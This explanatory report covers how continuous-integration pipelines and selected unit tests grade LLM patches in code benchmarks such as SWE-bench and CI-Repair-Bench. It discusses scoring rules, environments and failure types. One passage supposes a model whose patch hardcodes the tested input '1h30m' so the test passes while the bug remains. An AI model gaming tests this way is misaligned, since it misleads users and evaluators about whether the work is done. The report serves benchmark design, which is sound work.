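# Continuous-integration pipelines as graders for LLM code benchmarks

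## Continuous integration and its use as a grader for code models

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and checking every proposed change to a shared codebase. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), the standard description, explains that each member of a team merges their work into the common code at least daily, and an automated build with tests verifies every merge so that the team finds mistakes quickly. A project's pipeline is the full set of automated checks it runs on a change.

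Researchers also use these pipelines to measure how well large language models (LLMs) write code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For programming tasks, the rule is the difficult part because it has to determine whether the model's code is correct. A pipeline already returns a pass or a fail for every change that human contributors propose, so several benchmarks run a project's pipeline on the model's code and use the result as the score.

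### From pull request to merge

Most projects in this literature keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and each saved version is a commit. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature describes it in an issue. To resolve the issue, a contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers merge the edits, called a patch, into the main version.

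Opening the pull request starts the pipeline. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, each configured set of checks is called a workflow. Developers define the workflow in a text file and keep it in the repository with the code. A workflow contains one or more jobs, each with its own machine or container, and the jobs run in parallel unless the file makes one wait for another. Each job consists of steps, which are shell scripts or reusable pieces of automation and normally run in order. A matrix setting repeats a job for each combination of conditions, so testing three versions of Python on two operating systems takes six runs.

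Every command that a step runs returns an exit code, which is a whole number. GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions* defines zero as success and any other number as failure, and later actions do not run after a failure. A test run is reported as "failure" whether one test in a thousand fails or all of them do.

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a failed check blocks a merge only if the project has marked that check as required. Even a required check counts as satisfied when its status is "skipped" or "neutral", and by default administrators can bypass the rule. A benchmark that fails a patch for any failed check may therefore be stricter than the project is with its own contributors.

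In an invented example, a small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts text such as "45m" to minutes. A user reports in an issue that "1h30m" comes back as 60, because the function reads the first number and stops. A contributor rewrites the function to add up all the parts, writes a test that "1h30m" gives 90, and opens a pull request. The workflow has a single job, which builds the library, runs a linter and then runs the tests.

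The build installs the library and its dependencies and returns zero. The linter, a program that checks source code for style violations and likely errors without running it, finds an import that the rewritten function no longer needs and returns one, so the job stops before the tests run. The contributor deletes the import and pushes the patch again, and the pipeline starts over on a clean machine. This time the build, the linter and the new test pass, but an old test fails because the rewritten function crashes on empty text, for which the original returned 0. The contributor handles the empty case, every step of the third run returns zero, and a maintainer reads the patch and merges it. The pipeline recorded the same failure for the unused import and the crash, although only the crash would have harmed users.

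### The vocabulary of grading

The model receives the issue and the old code and has to write the fix. The human contributor's merged patch serves as the reference solution, called the golden patch. The oracle is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is correct, which here is mostly the pipeline's checks.

The test for "1h30m" is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the original code and passes after the golden patch is applied. The test for empty text is a pass-to-pass test because it passes both before and after the patch. Graders use pass-to-pass tests to detect broken features.

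Either kind of test can mislead. A model might write a patch that looks for the exact text "1h30m" and returns 90, but still handles "2h15m" incorrectly. If no test tries another combination, the grader passes an incorrect patch, which is called a false accept. Or suppose the contributor moved part of the work into a new helper function, and the new test file imports that helper by name. If a model repaired `parse_duration` without creating a helper of that name, the test file would not load and the grader would fail a correct patch, which is called a false reject.

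### From short functions to whole pipelines

Until about 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that comparing text cannot account for the vast range of programs that do the same thing. They also compared BLEU, a common similarity score, with the results of running the code, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. To replace text comparison, they introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short, hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (a unit test checks one small piece of code). A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. They found the most convincing argument for this method in how human developers judge code, since projects usually require new code to pass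 unit tests before it is integrated. The case for using CI as a grader follows from the same argument.

HumanEval grades models on standalone functions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended test-based grading to real repositories. It kept 2,294 of about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, selecting those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and changed test files, and that made at least one failing test pass. It split each pull request into a test patch, containing the edits to test files, and a golden patch, containing the remaining edits. The model gets the issue and the codebase but not the test patch.

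To grade an answer, a script returns the repository to the commit before the fix, installs it, applies the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the test files that the test patch touches. It then checks the log against two lists of tests, fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass, that Jimenez and colleagues compiled beforehand by running the golden patch. The model gets credit only if the log shows a pass for every test on both lists. A missing test counts as a failure, as does a patch that still will not apply after the script tries to repair its formatting.

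The median task has 51 further tests that check whether existing features still work. But only 40% of the tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test, so for most tasks a single test is the only evidence that the bug is fixed.

The best model in the first SWE-bench trial, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by software engineers, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A few unfair tests didn't change anyone's conclusions when models failed almost every task, but they can account for a good part of the failures that remain at 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, citing flawed tests and the leak of solutions into training data.

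The grading rule stayed in use as the tasks changed. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how later benchmarks improved the data, covered languages other than Python, added issues with images, and moved from bug fixes to new features. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) compares six benchmarks of this type, including SWE-bench, and lists test results as the deciding check for five.

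A second line of work uses the workflow files themselves. Saavedra, Silva and Monperrus (2024) present what they believe to be the first tool for collecting bug fixes through GitHub Actions in *GitBug-Actions*. The tool reruns a project's workflow locally in the environment its developers specified, but keeps only the jobs that run tests and the jobs those depend on. Rerunning the pipelines was hard, and only 1,626 of the 3,465 Go repositories they tried yielded test results. The trial benchmark contained 21 fixes.

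In *Long Code Arena*, Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024) use more of the pipeline for grading than unit tests alone. In one of their six tasks, the model receives a repository whose workflow has just failed, along with the log, and has to write a patch that makes the workflow succeed when run on GitHub. They rated 35 of the 77 cases as pure formatting problems, which unit tests would ordinarily miss.

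*SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) runs projects' own CI on fixes for issues in C++, Go, Python and Rust. One model writes the patch and another writes tests meant to break it. Muna and colleagues (2026) collected 567 CI failures from 103 Python repositories and accept a repair only if every job in the workflow succeeds. Despite its name, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not grade with a CI pipeline. It imitates the repeated cycle of integration but scores each round by unit tests in a container.

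### Why benchmark builders trust the pipeline

Abseil's *Continuous Integration*, a chapter from Google's book on software engineering, says the fundamental goal of CI is to catch problematic changes automatically and as early as possible, and CI was not designed for grading. In an ordinary project, a maintainer can still read the changes that pass, but a benchmark usually has no maintainer, so the grade is based only on the pipeline's result. There are good reasons to grade this way, but each depends on an assumption.

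A pipeline runs the code, which settles questions that comparing text cannot. Grading this way assumes that the checks exercise the behaviour that matters. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a benchmark that covers both single functions and whole repositories, states this condition and uses a model to write extra tests for functions and branches that the existing tests miss. The results must also be repeatable. A flaky check can produce different results when run again on the same code. Saavedra and colleagues ran each of 33 candidate fixes five times and discarded six because of flaky tests.

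The pipeline also encodes the project's own rules. Xu and colleagues argue that passing a unit test falls far below the standard of professional development, since real projects also enforce style and compatibility with existing code. Using the pipeline as a grader assumes that the rules in the workflow file are the ones maintainers care about, and that breaking any of them is reason enough to refuse a patch. The unused import in `parse_duration` is a case where these assumptions may not hold.

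Projects in many languages use CI, and most test tools report results through exit codes, so the same script can grade a Java project and a Python one. But passing is harder in some projects than in others, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Even within SWE-bench, which covers one language, tasks average about 121 tests and have as many as 9,459.

*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three stages of building an issue benchmark that have traditionally needed a lot of manual work: setting up the environment, writing a program to read each project's test logs, and confirming that the golden patch makes failing tests pass. It automates all three, using exit codes to read the results, and with one of its models a valid task cost $0.045. In a manual check of 2,085 test logs, the exit code always agreed with the human reading. This is strong evidence that exit codes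 report test results correctly. It does not show that the tests would lead to the same judgement as a competent reader of the patch, which is also necessary for replacing a human grader.

The last reason is probably the most persuasive. The pipeline has already passed the accepted human fix, so the task has at least one solution that passes the grader. Xu and colleagues keep only cases in which the human change passes all CI checks, and Guo and colleagues make it a fundamental assumption that the golden patch passes all relevant tests in a sound environment. But this reasoning assumes that the human fix is right and that checks which accept one correct patch will accept the others. For the first assumption, Xu and colleagues rely on the expert review that merged changes in popular repositories have typically gone through. The usual validation doesn't establish the second, because it runs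 the tests only on the original code and on the code with the golden patch. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two programs, but not that they will correctly grade the different program a model's patch produces.

### Whole pipelines and selected tests

Execution-based grading can refer to two different procedures. The first runs the project's full workflow, including its build, linter and tests, and counts a failure in any of them. The second runs only a list of relevant tests from the project, in a container that the benchmark's builders prepared. SWE-bench and most of its successors use the second procedure.

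The procedures can grade the same patch differently. The whole pipeline failed the contributor's second attempt at `parse_duration`, which crashed on empty text. Under SWE-bench's rule, the outcome would depend on which file held the old test. The patch would fail if the old test was in the file to which the contributor added the new test, but it would pass if the old test was in any other file, because that test would not run. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that only tests in the files of the test patch run, so a patch can pass and still break something elsewhere.

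Most published audits of execution-based grading, including OpenAI's, examined selected tests, and some of their findings apply less strongly to whole pipelines. If a pipeline runs the full test suite, including the contributor's new tests, in the same environment, it will reject every patch that the selected tests reject. Evidence that the selected tests reject correct patches therefore applies to the pipeline too. Evidence that they accept bad patches is weaker for the pipeline, because one of its other checks might have rejected those patches.

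## How a pipeline run is turned into a verdict on a patch

A benchmark that grades with a whole pipeline needs cases in which a project's own checks failed and someone later made them pass. CI-Repair-Bench, which Muna and colleagues released in April 2026, has 567 such cases. The model gets the repository at a commit that failed CI, the workflow file and the log of the failed run, and must write a patch that makes the workflow succeed. In SWE-bench, the model gets a user's issue instead of the workflow file and log.

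### Finding failures with a known repair

Muna and colleagues started from Python repositories that used GitHub Actions, had at least 1,000 stars and forks (users' bookmarks and copies) and had been active in the previous 90 days. They searched each repository's history for a commit on which a workflow failed, and paired it with the next commit on the same branch on which that workflow succeeded. The difference between the two commits therefore contains a working repair.

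Many pairs are unsuitable for grading, so the team kept only those in which the human had changed at least one Python file. They also dropped workflows for releases, deployment or documentation updates. They checked the rest by hand and removed workflows that cannot run in a public copy of the repository because they need private machines, secret access keys or a service that no longer exists. They also removed cases with unstable results.

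The successful commit may also include refactoring or new features unrelated to the failure. The team used the log and the workflow's steps to pick out the relevant edits, applied them to the failing commit a few at a time and reran the workflow. The smallest set of edits that made it pass became the reference fix. This fix shows which files needed changing, but a model's patch is judged only by rerunning the workflow.

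Finally, the team reran both versions, requiring the failing commit to fail again and the reference fix to pass. This step matters because changes outside the repository can alter the result. For example, if a faulty dependency release caused the original failure and its maintainers have since withdrawn it, the old commit now passes and an empty patch would count as a repair.

Bogomolov and colleagues built the CI task in Long Code Arena in much the same way, on a smaller scale. They searched the 100 largest Python repositories in their collection and took at most three pairs from each workflow on a branch, so that no single project would dominate. They discarded runs longer than ten minutes and checked by hand that each log contained the information needed for the repair.

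These pairs include only mistakes that a pipeline caught at the time. They would miss the bug in `parse_duration`, because every check passed until the contributor wrote a test for "1h30m". For GitBug-Actions, Saavedra and colleagues therefore also accept pairs in which both commits passed CI but the old code fails the new commit's tests.

### From job results to a score

To grade a model's patch, the CI-Repair-Bench script checks out the failing commit on a new branch and tries to apply the patch. The patch must apply without conflicts and may modify only files that exist at that commit. Taken literally, the second condition would stop a repair that adds a new file from reaching the pipeline. If the patch applies, the script starts the workflow, waits for it to finish and records the status of every job.

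The verdict is a logical AND over the jobs. For a workflow with n jobs, let s₁(p) be 1 if the first job succeeds with patch p and 0 if it does not, and so on for the others. Then the verdict V(p) is

V(p) = s₁(p) ∧ s₂(p) ∧ … ∧ sₙ(p)

where ∧ means "and". V(p) is 1 only if every job succeeds. A patch that repairs nine jobs out of ten gets the same 0 as a patch that repairs none.

Each case allows one attempt. If D is the set of all cases and S is the set of cases whose workflow passes with the model's patch, then

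success rate = |S| / |D| × 100

The vertical bars stand for the number of cases in a set. D includes cases where the model produced no usable patch or the workflow could not start, and these count as failures.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did best of the four models that Muna and colleagues tested. It produced a patch that applied in 455 of 567 cases, and 107 of those patches passed, for a success rate of 18.9% (107/567). Of the 460 failures, 112 never reached the pipeline and 348 ran but failed at least one job. Dividing by the 455 applied patches instead would give 23.5%, the pass rate among patches that could be run.

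The other three models scored between 7.9% and 15.9%. None of the four is current, so these scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do. The comparison between them will stay useful for longer, since it shows that models with similar accuracy at finding the right file can differ greatly in how often their patches pass every job. GPT-4o-mini came last, although 420 of its patches applied. Its first guess at a file that needed changing was right in 42.5% of cases, against 45.3% for GPT-5-mini, but it repaired fewer than half as many failures.

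The score also depends on the repair system around the model. In the main experiment, the model read the log piece by piece and built up a summary of the failure. With a keyword search of the log instead, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 18.9% to 10.6% under the same grader.

A patch must pass every check, but a job normally stops at its first failing step, so the log may not mention later problems. If a benchmark paired the contributor's first push of `parse_duration` with the third, a model would see a log about the unused import but would also have to fix the crash on empty text. Muna and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the logs, and they count 893 failure labels across their 567 cases, which means many cases involve more than one kind of failure. The models in this experiment had a single attempt, whereas human contributors can push again when the next problem appears. Some of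 the 348 failed patches may have fixed everything the log reported.

### Where the checks run

CI-Repair-Bench and Long Code Arena both use GitHub's hosted machines, called runners. For each patch, Long Code Arena uploads a branch to its own copy of the repository, lets GitHub run the workflow there and collects the result. Running the workflow on GitHub gives results close to what the project's contributors see.

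The drawback is that GitHub controls the machine. Each runner starts from an image, a snapshot of an operating system with tools already installed, and the repository doesn't record everything in the image. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of compilation errors from GitHub Actions, calls this opacity a serious obstacle to reproducing failures. The image can also change while the workflow file stays the same. GitHub (2026) scheduled a switch to Visual Studio 2026, a newer set of compilers and build tools, for every job labelled "windows-latest" or "windows-2025" in the week starting 8 June. The same patch could run under different compilers before and after that week.

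The alternative is to run the workflow locally with act, an open-source program that reads GitHub's workflow files and runs the jobs in Docker containers. A container is an isolated environment that packages software with its dependencies. Saavedra and colleagues built GitBug-Actions on act so that their benchmark would not depend on an outside service, and *GitBug-Java* (2024) used their tool to collect recent Java bugs. SwingArena also uses act, and it pins the container images so that every run starts from the same version.

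Local runs are easier to repeat but less faithful to GitHub's environment. The nektos/act documentation describes the tool's default images as "intentionally incomplete" and warns that some software will not work in a container even when properly installed, because GitHub uses full virtual machines. An image closer to GitHub's takes up more than 18 GB. Windows and macOS jobs can run only on a computer with that operating system.

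Some workflow settings also have no effect in act. nektos/act's *Unsupported functionality* lists job time limits, job permissions and the setting that lets a job fail without failing the workflow, although the list may be out of date. A project might test against an unreleased version of Python and use that last setting to allow the job to fail. If act ignores the setting, the grader will fail a patch because of a job failure that the project allows.

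SwingArena describes its local runs as preserving the exact logic, dependencies and toolchains that human developers use. This is too strong as a general statement, given the gaps listed in act's documentation. Before each task, SwingArena runs the human fix through CI, which exposes workflows that cannot work locally at all. This check would not expose a job that succeeds in the container with a model's patch but would have failed on GitHub's machine.

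SWE-bench and SWE-CI skip the CI workflow and run a fixed test command in a container. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), SWE-CI's grader runs tests from a later version of the project against the current code. One model turns the failures into written requirements, another edits the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the round limit is reached. SWE-CI's published release has 226 tasks. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers on the benchmark.

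A workflow can also be used to build such a container. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code model, runs projects' workflows with act and saves the container at the point where the tests run, with every dependency installed. It edits the workflows so that jobs continue after noncritical errors. This is sensible for building environments in bulk, but it would make a grader unreliable if its verdict depends on detecting every error.

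### Exit codes and test logs

The grader has to turn the output of the checks into a pass or a fail. SWE-bench looks up each test by name in the log, so it needs a parser (a small program that extracts the results) for every log format.

For SWE-Factory, Guo and colleagues use the exit code instead. Their script runs the test command, immediately saves its exit code in a variable, and prints the code on a line with a fixed marker, so the grader only has to find that line. The script must save the code immediately because later commands return their own exit codes. In one of their scripts, the next command is a Git checkout, and without the saved value the script would return the checkout's exit code instead of the test command's.

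The reported perfect agreement with human readers covers logs from 2,085 of the 2,118 planned runs. The other 33 runs produced no verdict, because the environment did not build in 24 of them and the script ended without a valid exit code in nine.

An exit code gives less information than a log because it covers the whole command, so it cannot show which test failed or whether any test ran. Guo and colleagues tested how well exit codes select valid tasks. They ran the tests before and after the golden patch in 1,030 cases and accepted a case if the exit code changed from nonzero to zero. Human annotators agreed with 718 of the 778 cases selected, a precision of 92%, and found no valid case that the method had missed.

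In the other 60, the tests could not start on the old code. In one case, from the Python library attrs, the golden patch adds a function called `to_bool`, and the new test file imports it by that name. On the old code the import fails and the exit code is nonzero, just as if a test had run and found the bug. As with the helper function in the `parse_duration` example, a correct patch that uses another name becomes a false reject. Guo and colleagues recommend removing such cases, which someone has to identify by looking at the log.

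Reading results test by test also lets a grader exclude individual tests. If one test in a file fails even with the golden patch, SWE-bench can leave it off both of its lists and still use the others. With exit codes, that test makes the whole command fail, and the case can't be used unless someone changes the command. Saavedra and colleagues combine the approaches by running the project's workflow with its test commands modified to produce reports, which they then parse.

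The loss of detail matters less for CI-Repair-Bench, because it requires everything to pass. Parsing is useful for determining whether particular tests passed or why a patch failed.

### What a simplified workflow leaves out

The abstract of the CI-Repair-Bench paper describes rerunning the original workflows in full, but the method section says that Muna and colleagues first standardise each workflow by rewriting it into a simpler version that starts on a single push. They leave the remaining validation steps unchanged, including the commands, tool settings and dependencies between jobs. Every benchmark that reuses workflows makes cuts of this kind, though the exact cuts differ.

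| Part of the pipeline | Bogomolov and colleagues | Saavedra and colleagues | Muna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other workflows | Delete them | Run only the test workflow | Discard them |
| Operating systems | Keep the workflow's own | Use Ubuntu Linux for every job | Remove duplicate runs |
| Language versions | Keep the workflow's own | Keep the first combination in the matrix | Remove duplicate runs |
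| Jobs and steps within the workflow | Keep them | Keep test jobs and the jobs they depend on | Remove publishing and release steps |
| Workflows that need secrets | Drop the case | Drop the repository if no test results appear | Drop the case |

Some of these cuts do not make the grading less thorough. A step that uploads a finished package to a public index, for example, does not test the code, and a benchmark should not publish a model's patch. Running fewer jobs also reduces the chance of a failure unrelated to the patch. If each of six jobs had an independent 1% chance of such a failure, a correct patch would fail about 6% of the time, compared with 1% for a single job.

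Other cuts remove real checks. Projects use a matrix because code can work in one environment and fail in another. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) gives the example of Flacoco, a fault-locating tool whose workflow combines different Java versions, compiler versions and machine types. A grader that keeps one combination will miss a patch that breaks the code only in the others.

Suppose `parse_duration` belongs to a library that supports Python 3.9 and later, and a model repairs it with a `match` statement, which Python introduced in version 3.10. The file would not load on 3.9, so the project's full matrix would reject the patch, but a simplified workflow that runs only Python 3.13 would accept it. Similarly, a workflow that runs only on Linux could accept code that depends on Linux file paths and fails on Windows.

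CI-Repair-Bench can also miss errors that a patch introduces in other workflows, because it reruns only the workflow that failed. Many projects put their tests in one workflow file and their type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, in another. If the test workflow failed, a patch could make the tests pass by returning text where the rest of the program expects a number. This could break the type-checking workflow, but the benchmark would still record a successful repair.

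If the remaining jobs behave as before, these errors can raise the success rate on a given set of cases but not lower it. A patch that passes every job in the full pipeline also passes any selection of those jobs, but a patch that passes the selection may fail the rest. GPT-5-mini's 18.9% is therefore an upper limit on its success rate under the full workflows. Measuring any difference would require rerunning the 107 accepted patches under the projects' full workflows.

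As a safeguard, Muna and colleagues run the developers' fix under the simplified workflow and keep the case only if the outcome matches that of the original workflow. This catches mistakes in the rewriting, such as a deleted step that a later step needed. But it compares the two workflows only on code that humans wrote, and the human fix had already passed on every platform. The comparison therefore never includes a patch that works on one version of Python and breaks on another, which is where the two workflows would disagree.

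Dropping whole cases changes which failures the benchmark includes, but not the verdict on any patch. Workflows that need secrets often test the code against an outside service, and runs longer than ten minutes tend to come from large test suites. Without them, the remaining failures are probably skewed towards quick, self-contained checks. A few repositories also supply a large share of the 567 cases, so the overall success rate depends a good deal on those projects' rules.

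### Running cost and upkeep

Machine time is cheap. GitHub's standard runners are free in public repositories. In private ones, once an account has used up its free minutes, a two-core Linux machine costs $0.006 a minute, a Windows machine $0.010 and a macOS machine $0.062. Testing each of GPT-5-mini's 455 applied patches for ten minutes on one paid machine would have cost about $27 on Linux and about $282 on macOS, which gives benchmark builders a reason to cut operating systems from the matrix.

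The model costs more than the Linux machines would. Muna and colleagues spent $295.12 on GPT-5-mini for the whole benchmark, or about $2.76 for each successful repair. The version with keyword search cost $62.03 and repaired fewer failures. Saavedra and colleagues needed about 54 hours on a 64-core server to search one month of Go commits for cases. They dropped six fixes that could not run without internet access, then read the final 21 and considered 17 good enough for a real benchmark.

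Keeping the cases working is harder than paying for them. GitHub deletes workflow logs after 90 days by default, which is why both CI-Repair-Bench and Long Code Arena drew on recently active projects. Until October 2026, GitHub kept the record of whether a run passed or failed for more than 400 days. *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) announced the change that makes these records expire with the logs. Public repositories can keep their records for at most 90 days and private ones for up to 400, according to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*. Anyone who wants to mine public failures now has to copy the logs and results within three months. The same limit applies to the benchmark's own grading runs in a public repository.

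Runner images expire too. According to endoflife.date's *GitHub Actions Runner Images*, GitHub fully supports at most two images per operating system family. It withdrew Ubuntu 20.04 in April 2025 and macOS 14 in November 2026, and plans to withdraw Ubuntu 22.04 in April 2027. A workflow that names a withdrawn image cannot run until someone edits it. Before withdrawing an image, GitHub deliberately fails jobs that use it for short periods to warn their owners. GitHub (2025) scheduled several of these interruptions for Ubuntu 20.04 in March 2025, the first lasting eight hours. A benchmark that used that image during those hours would have failed every patch it graded.

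Muna and colleagues therefore rerun their cases periodically. When an image, package or service disappears, they move the workflow to the nearest configuration that still works. When the new configuration causes further failures, for instance because a newer tool has stricter rules, they add the smallest necessary code changes to the reference fix and update the logs to match. The case stays usable, but the model now has to make changes that the original developer did not. Scores from before and after such an update are for slightly different tasks, so anyone comparing models needs to state which version of the benchmark each was tested on.

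Saavedra and colleagues avoid this by storing each case as a container that includes all its dependencies and runs without a network connection. They had reason to worry about decay, since they cite an earlier study by Zhu and Rubio-González in which the share of bugs that could still be reproduced ranged from 26.6% to 96.9% across existing collections. A stored container keeps the task fixed for as long as the container itself can run, but the tools inside it become outdated, so its verdict may eventually differ from that of the project's current pipeline.

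## What the full pipeline catches that selected unit tests do not

The main argument for grading with a whole pipeline is that it enforces all of a project's requirements for a change: a working build, compatible dependencies, consistent style, security rules and working existing features. Selected tests enforce some of these indirectly. For example, a C++ patch that doesn't compile also fails its tests. The pipeline catches more only when a patch passes the selected tests but fails another check.

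The most direct way to count such patches would be to grade the same set with both the selected unit tests and the full pipeline. SwingArena provides less direct evidence, from a manual inspection of failed trials.

### SwingArena's failed trials

Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 failed trials across the four languages and sorted them into four classes. The last column below is inferred from their descriptions.

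| Cause of failure | Share | Would selected tests have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix across several files | 31% | Often, but not if the neglected file has its own tests |
| Wrong part of the codebase retrieved | 26% | Almost always, because the bug remains |
| Style or security violation | 24% | No |
| Fragile tests | 19% | No, because the fault lies in the tests |

The clearest gain from using a pipeline is that it catches style and security violations. Xu and colleagues describe patches with these violations as functionally correct but in breach of the project's other standards, and the rate reached 35% in projects with strict security rules. With only 100 trials, the true rate behind the 24% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 33%.

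Both kinds of grading catch some incomplete fixes, but selected tests can miss others that the full pipeline catches. A typical incomplete fix changes a C++ function but not the header file that declares it, and that patch fails to compile under either kind of grading. Python has no such compiler check. Suppose a scheduling module calls `parse_duration` and expects a whole number of minutes, but a model's patch makes the function return hours and minutes separately. If the model updates the caller named in the issue but not the scheduler, the selected tests can pass while the scheduler's own tests, in another file, fail.

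The 19% with fragile tests shouldn't count in the pipeline's favour. A second model writes some of SwingArena's tests, and these tests failed because of timing or available resources, so the patches may have been fine. The 26% with the wrong context depends heavily on the benchmark's design. SwingArena shows the model at most five files, and its initial keyword search ranked the right file in the top ten for only 20.7% of queries. An agent that can open any file would probably have fewer such failures. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues attribute only about 15% of failures to retrieval, so all four shares are rough.

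Excluding those two classes, 24 of the remaining 55 failures are style or security violations. That is a large share, but the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) are all old now. Xu and colleagues already saw better security practice in the newer ones.

### Repairs by type of failure

CI-Repair-Bench shows which checks human contributors fail, and which of those failures a model can repair. Muna and colleagues labelled each case with one or more of 12 failure types, based on the log and the human fix. The table gives the results with their default method of reading the logs.

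| Failure type | Cases | Repaired by GPT-5-mini | Best of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 43 (35.5%) | 43 (35.5%) |
| Linting | 208 | 37 (17.8%) | 37 (17.8%) |
| Test failure | 115 | 15 (13.0%) | 15 (13.0%) |
| Runtime error | 85 | 9 (10.6%) | 14 (16.5%) |
| Syntax error | 68 | 7 (10.3%) | 10 (14.7%) |
| Assertion error | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| Dependency conflict | 148 | 10 (6.8%) | 10 (6.8%) |
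| Environment error | 32 | 1 (3.1%) | 3 (9.4%) |
| Configuration error | 34 | 1 (2.9%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| Package installation | 48 | 0 | 1 (2.1%) |
| Documentation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Type checking | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Formatting, linting, documentation and type checking make up 335 of the 893 labels (38%), and unit tests would miss nearly all of these. Another 262 labels (29%) concern dependencies, installation, configuration or the machine. These problems seldom arise in SWE-bench and its successors, because the benchmark's builders have prepared a container in which the golden patch works. The remaining 296 labels (33%) are for code that crashes, does not parse or fails a test, which are the kinds of failure that selected tests are meant to catch. About two thirds of what stopped these contributors was therefore of other kinds. The figure describes human commits, though, and models may fail in different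 proportions.

Formatting failures are the easiest to repair, partly because the log shows the broken rule and usually the file and line. The model also does not have to write code when a tool in the workflow enforces the rule. It only has to produce the commands that install and run the tool, which then rewrites the file.

A dependency log is much less helpful. It may show that two packages need incompatible versions of a third, but not which version limits the project can relax. It may show that a package is missing, but not which configuration file should have listed it. Fixing an environment error can require matching changes to the workflow, the dependency list and the source code, and a wrong guess often shows up only on the next run, which the models did not get.

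Muna and colleagues conclude that how precisely the log locates an error matters and that model strength doesn't. The first claim is well supported, since the ranking of error types by difficulty was broadly the same for all four models. The second is too strong, because the stronger model did help where the log was already clear. Formatting repairs rose from 17 with GPT-4o-mini to 43 with GPT-5-mini, while package installation repairs stayed at zero. The experiment also did not test an agent that can install packages and rerun the build, which might do much better on the hard types.

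The mix of types also affects what the overall score means. Formatting and linting account for 80 of the 126 labels that GPT-5-mini repaired. It repaired 46 of the 564 labels of other types, or 8.2%, so a reader who takes the benchmark's 18.9% as a measure of debugging skill will overestimate the model.

### Security depends on what the project checks

None of the 12 failure types in CI-Repair-Bench is specific to security. Some projects' security scanners may have reported their findings as linting errors or run in workflows that the benchmark discarded. Either way, CI-Repair-Bench provides no separate evidence that pipelines enforce security, and SwingArena reports security together with style.

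A pipeline can only enforce the security checks that its maintainers have written, so a benchmark that borrows a project's pipeline will accept insecure programs if the project has no tests that imitate an attacker. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a study of software built by LLM agents, found programs that passed their public tests and were still open to attack. It recommends adding tests that imitate an attacker to the CI pipeline. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a benchmark based on 150 real vulnerabilities, in which the best of six agents wrote working, secure code for only 25.1% of 450 tasks.

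### Regressions and long series of changes

Running every test in the project will catch more regressions (changes that break something that worked before) than running a few files, enough to noticeably affect scores. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running only the test files that the human pull request changed inflates results, and suggests running all the developers' tests by default. This doesn't require a CI pipeline, since a container can also run the full suite.

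SWE-CI tests for regressions over a long series of changes. The March 2026 paper describes 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task has a starting commit and a target commit, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The benchmark does not test whole pipelines, because Chen and colleagues use only unit tests for grading, with no linter, security scan or tests on several platforms. They also chose periods in which the project's dependencies stayed the same, so models never face the dependency conflicts that were so hard to repair in CI-Repair-Bench.

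In the SWE-CI cycle, the same model normally acts as both architect and programmer. In each round, the architect turns the failing tests into at most five requirements, and the programmer edits the code to meet them. Neither role may run the tests, and the loop stops after at most 20 rounds. Each round starts from the code the previous round produced, so mistakes carry over.

The score for a round is called the normalised change, a. Let n be the number of tests that pass now, n₀ the number that passed at the start and nₜ the number that pass on the target version. Then

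a = (n − n₀) / (nₜ − n₀) if n ≥ n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n < n₀

A score of 1 means that the model has closed the whole gap, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that every test that passed at the start now fails. EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over k rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᵏaₖ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

If γ is 1, all rounds count equally. A larger γ gives more weight to later rounds, when the effects of early decisions should be visible.

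For example, suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 120 pass on the target version. A model's code passes 110 tests after the first round, 90 after the second and 120 after the third. The normalised changes are 0.5, −0.1 and 1. The EvoScore is 0.47 with γ = 1 and 0.61 with γ = 2, because the higher γ gives the final round more weight.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Losing ten of the original tests lowers the score by 0.1, while gaining ten of the missing 20 raises it by 0.5. Because n is only a total, a round that repairs 15 tests and breaks five gets the same score as one that repairs ten and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test later fails.

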